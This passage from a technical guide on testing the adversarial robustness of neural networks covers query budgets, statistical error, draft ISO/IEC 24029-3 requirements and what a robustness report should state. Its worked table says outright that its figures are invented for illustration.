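Suppose a tester can afford 4 million queries and has to choose between 1,000 pictures with 4,000 queries each and 4,000 pictures with 1,000 queries each. The true robust accuracy and both search errors in this table are invented for illustration:

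| | 1,000 pictures, 4,000 queries each | 4,000 pictures, 1,000 queries each |
|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Overestimate from incomplete search | 2 points | 7 points |
| Expected result | 52% | 57% |
| 95% sampling margin | ±3.1 points | ±1.5 points |
| Typical interval | 48.9% to 55.1% | 55.5% to 58.5% |

The larger test gives a narrower interval, but the true value is well outside it.

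The larger test is better only if the shorter search misses very little. The expected squared error is the square of the search error plus the square of the standard error. The standard error is 1.58 points for 1,000 pictures and 0.79 for 4,000. If the longer search were perfect, the shorter one could be off by up to about 1.4 points and still give a smaller total error. If the longer search is off by 2 points, the shorter one can be off by at most 2.4.

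Results from Scionis and colleagues suggest that the best division depends on the norm. Raising the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered robust accuracy at the usual ε by at most 0.6 points under ℓ∞ across their 30 models, but by up to 3.2 points under ℓ1. These drops come only from more search with the same kinds of attack, so the true errors may be larger.

A pilot test can help the tester choose. The tester runs the longer search on some of the pictures and counts how many break only after the first 1,000 queries. If none of 100 pictures breaks that late, the extra loss could still be as high as 3 points, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a loss of 1.4 points takes at least 220 pictures, which can require up to 880,000 queries. The pilot results still count towards the final test.

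### What official guidance asks for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview of existing methods, and Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in late 2026. Voting on it closed in April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, and ISO's page lists it as under development.

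The draft of Part 3, dated December 2025, requires organisations to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. ISO (2025) also requires them to document how they chose and altered the test data, and to repeat the assessment during operation as often as the risk warrants. The draft uses the term "not sound" for methods that estimate failure probabilities, meaning that they give no guarantee. It recommends using estimates based on the steepest slope, the approach behind CLEVER, only to compare models.

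These rules prevent a developer from moving the threshold afterwards, but they don't specify how strong the test must be. The two-sentence clause on adversarial robustness suggests measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, and lists PGD and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, among the possible attacks. It gives no number of steps, restarts or test inputs, so a one-step attack and a thorough search would both satisfy it.

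The draft also compares the measured failure rate with the threshold without allowing for sampling error. With a threshold of 1%, a model that passed all ten tests would count as robust, although its true failure rate could be as high as 26%. This method may change before publication.

NIST describes its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of common terms, a classification of attacks and a discussion of defences and their limits. A tester can use it to specify the attacker's access and goal, but it doesn't give a search budget. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and standards in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, and listed standardised certification procedures or benchmarks as still needed.

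### What a report must state

Maho and colleagues complain that papers rarely give an attack's parameters, although its power depends heavily on them. Without those parameters, a reader can't tell a robust model from a weak test. A report should state:

- the exact model, including any filters around it, and the attacker's access
- the number of test inputs, where they came from, and whether inputs that the model already gets wrong count as failures
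- the norm, ε and scale of the input values, or the rules for altering text
- every attack tried, with its loss, step size, steps, restarts and queries per input, and the number of draws averaged if the model is random
- how the result changed when the tester at least doubled the search and added a different attack, and what the diagnostic checks found
- for random sampling, the distribution, the number of draws and the confidence level
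- for language models, the number of attempts per case, what counts as one attempt, the judge and its error rate, and whether any figure is an extrapolation
- which choices the tester made before seeing the results

The wording of the conclusion matters as much as the settings. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) puts the rule for attacks simply: if an attack succeeds on a share E₁ of the inputs, at most 1 − E₁ can be robust. The words "at most" should therefore stay in the conclusion. The table applies the same care to other results:

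| Result | What the tester can write | What the tester can't write |
|---|---|---|
| An attack breaks 400 of 1,000 pictures | At most 60% of these pictures are robust at this norm and ε | 60% of these pictures are robust |
| An attack with 4,000 queries fails on one picture | This attack found no adversarial example in 4,000 queries | This picture has no adversarial example |
| A verifier proves one picture robust | No allowed change makes this network misclassify this picture, provided that the verifier is correct | The network is robust on similar pictures |
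| 3,000 random changes cause no failure | The failure rate under this distribution is below 0.1% with 95% confidence | An attacker has less than a 0.1% chance of success |
| 200 attempts on each of 40 language-model cases all fail | This attack had no success that the judge recognised | The model can't be made to do this |

A confidence interval also needs careful wording, because an attack can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. If 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures survive an attack, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 62.5% of pictures from the same source are robust. The tester can't use the same data to set a minimum, since a better attack might break all 600.
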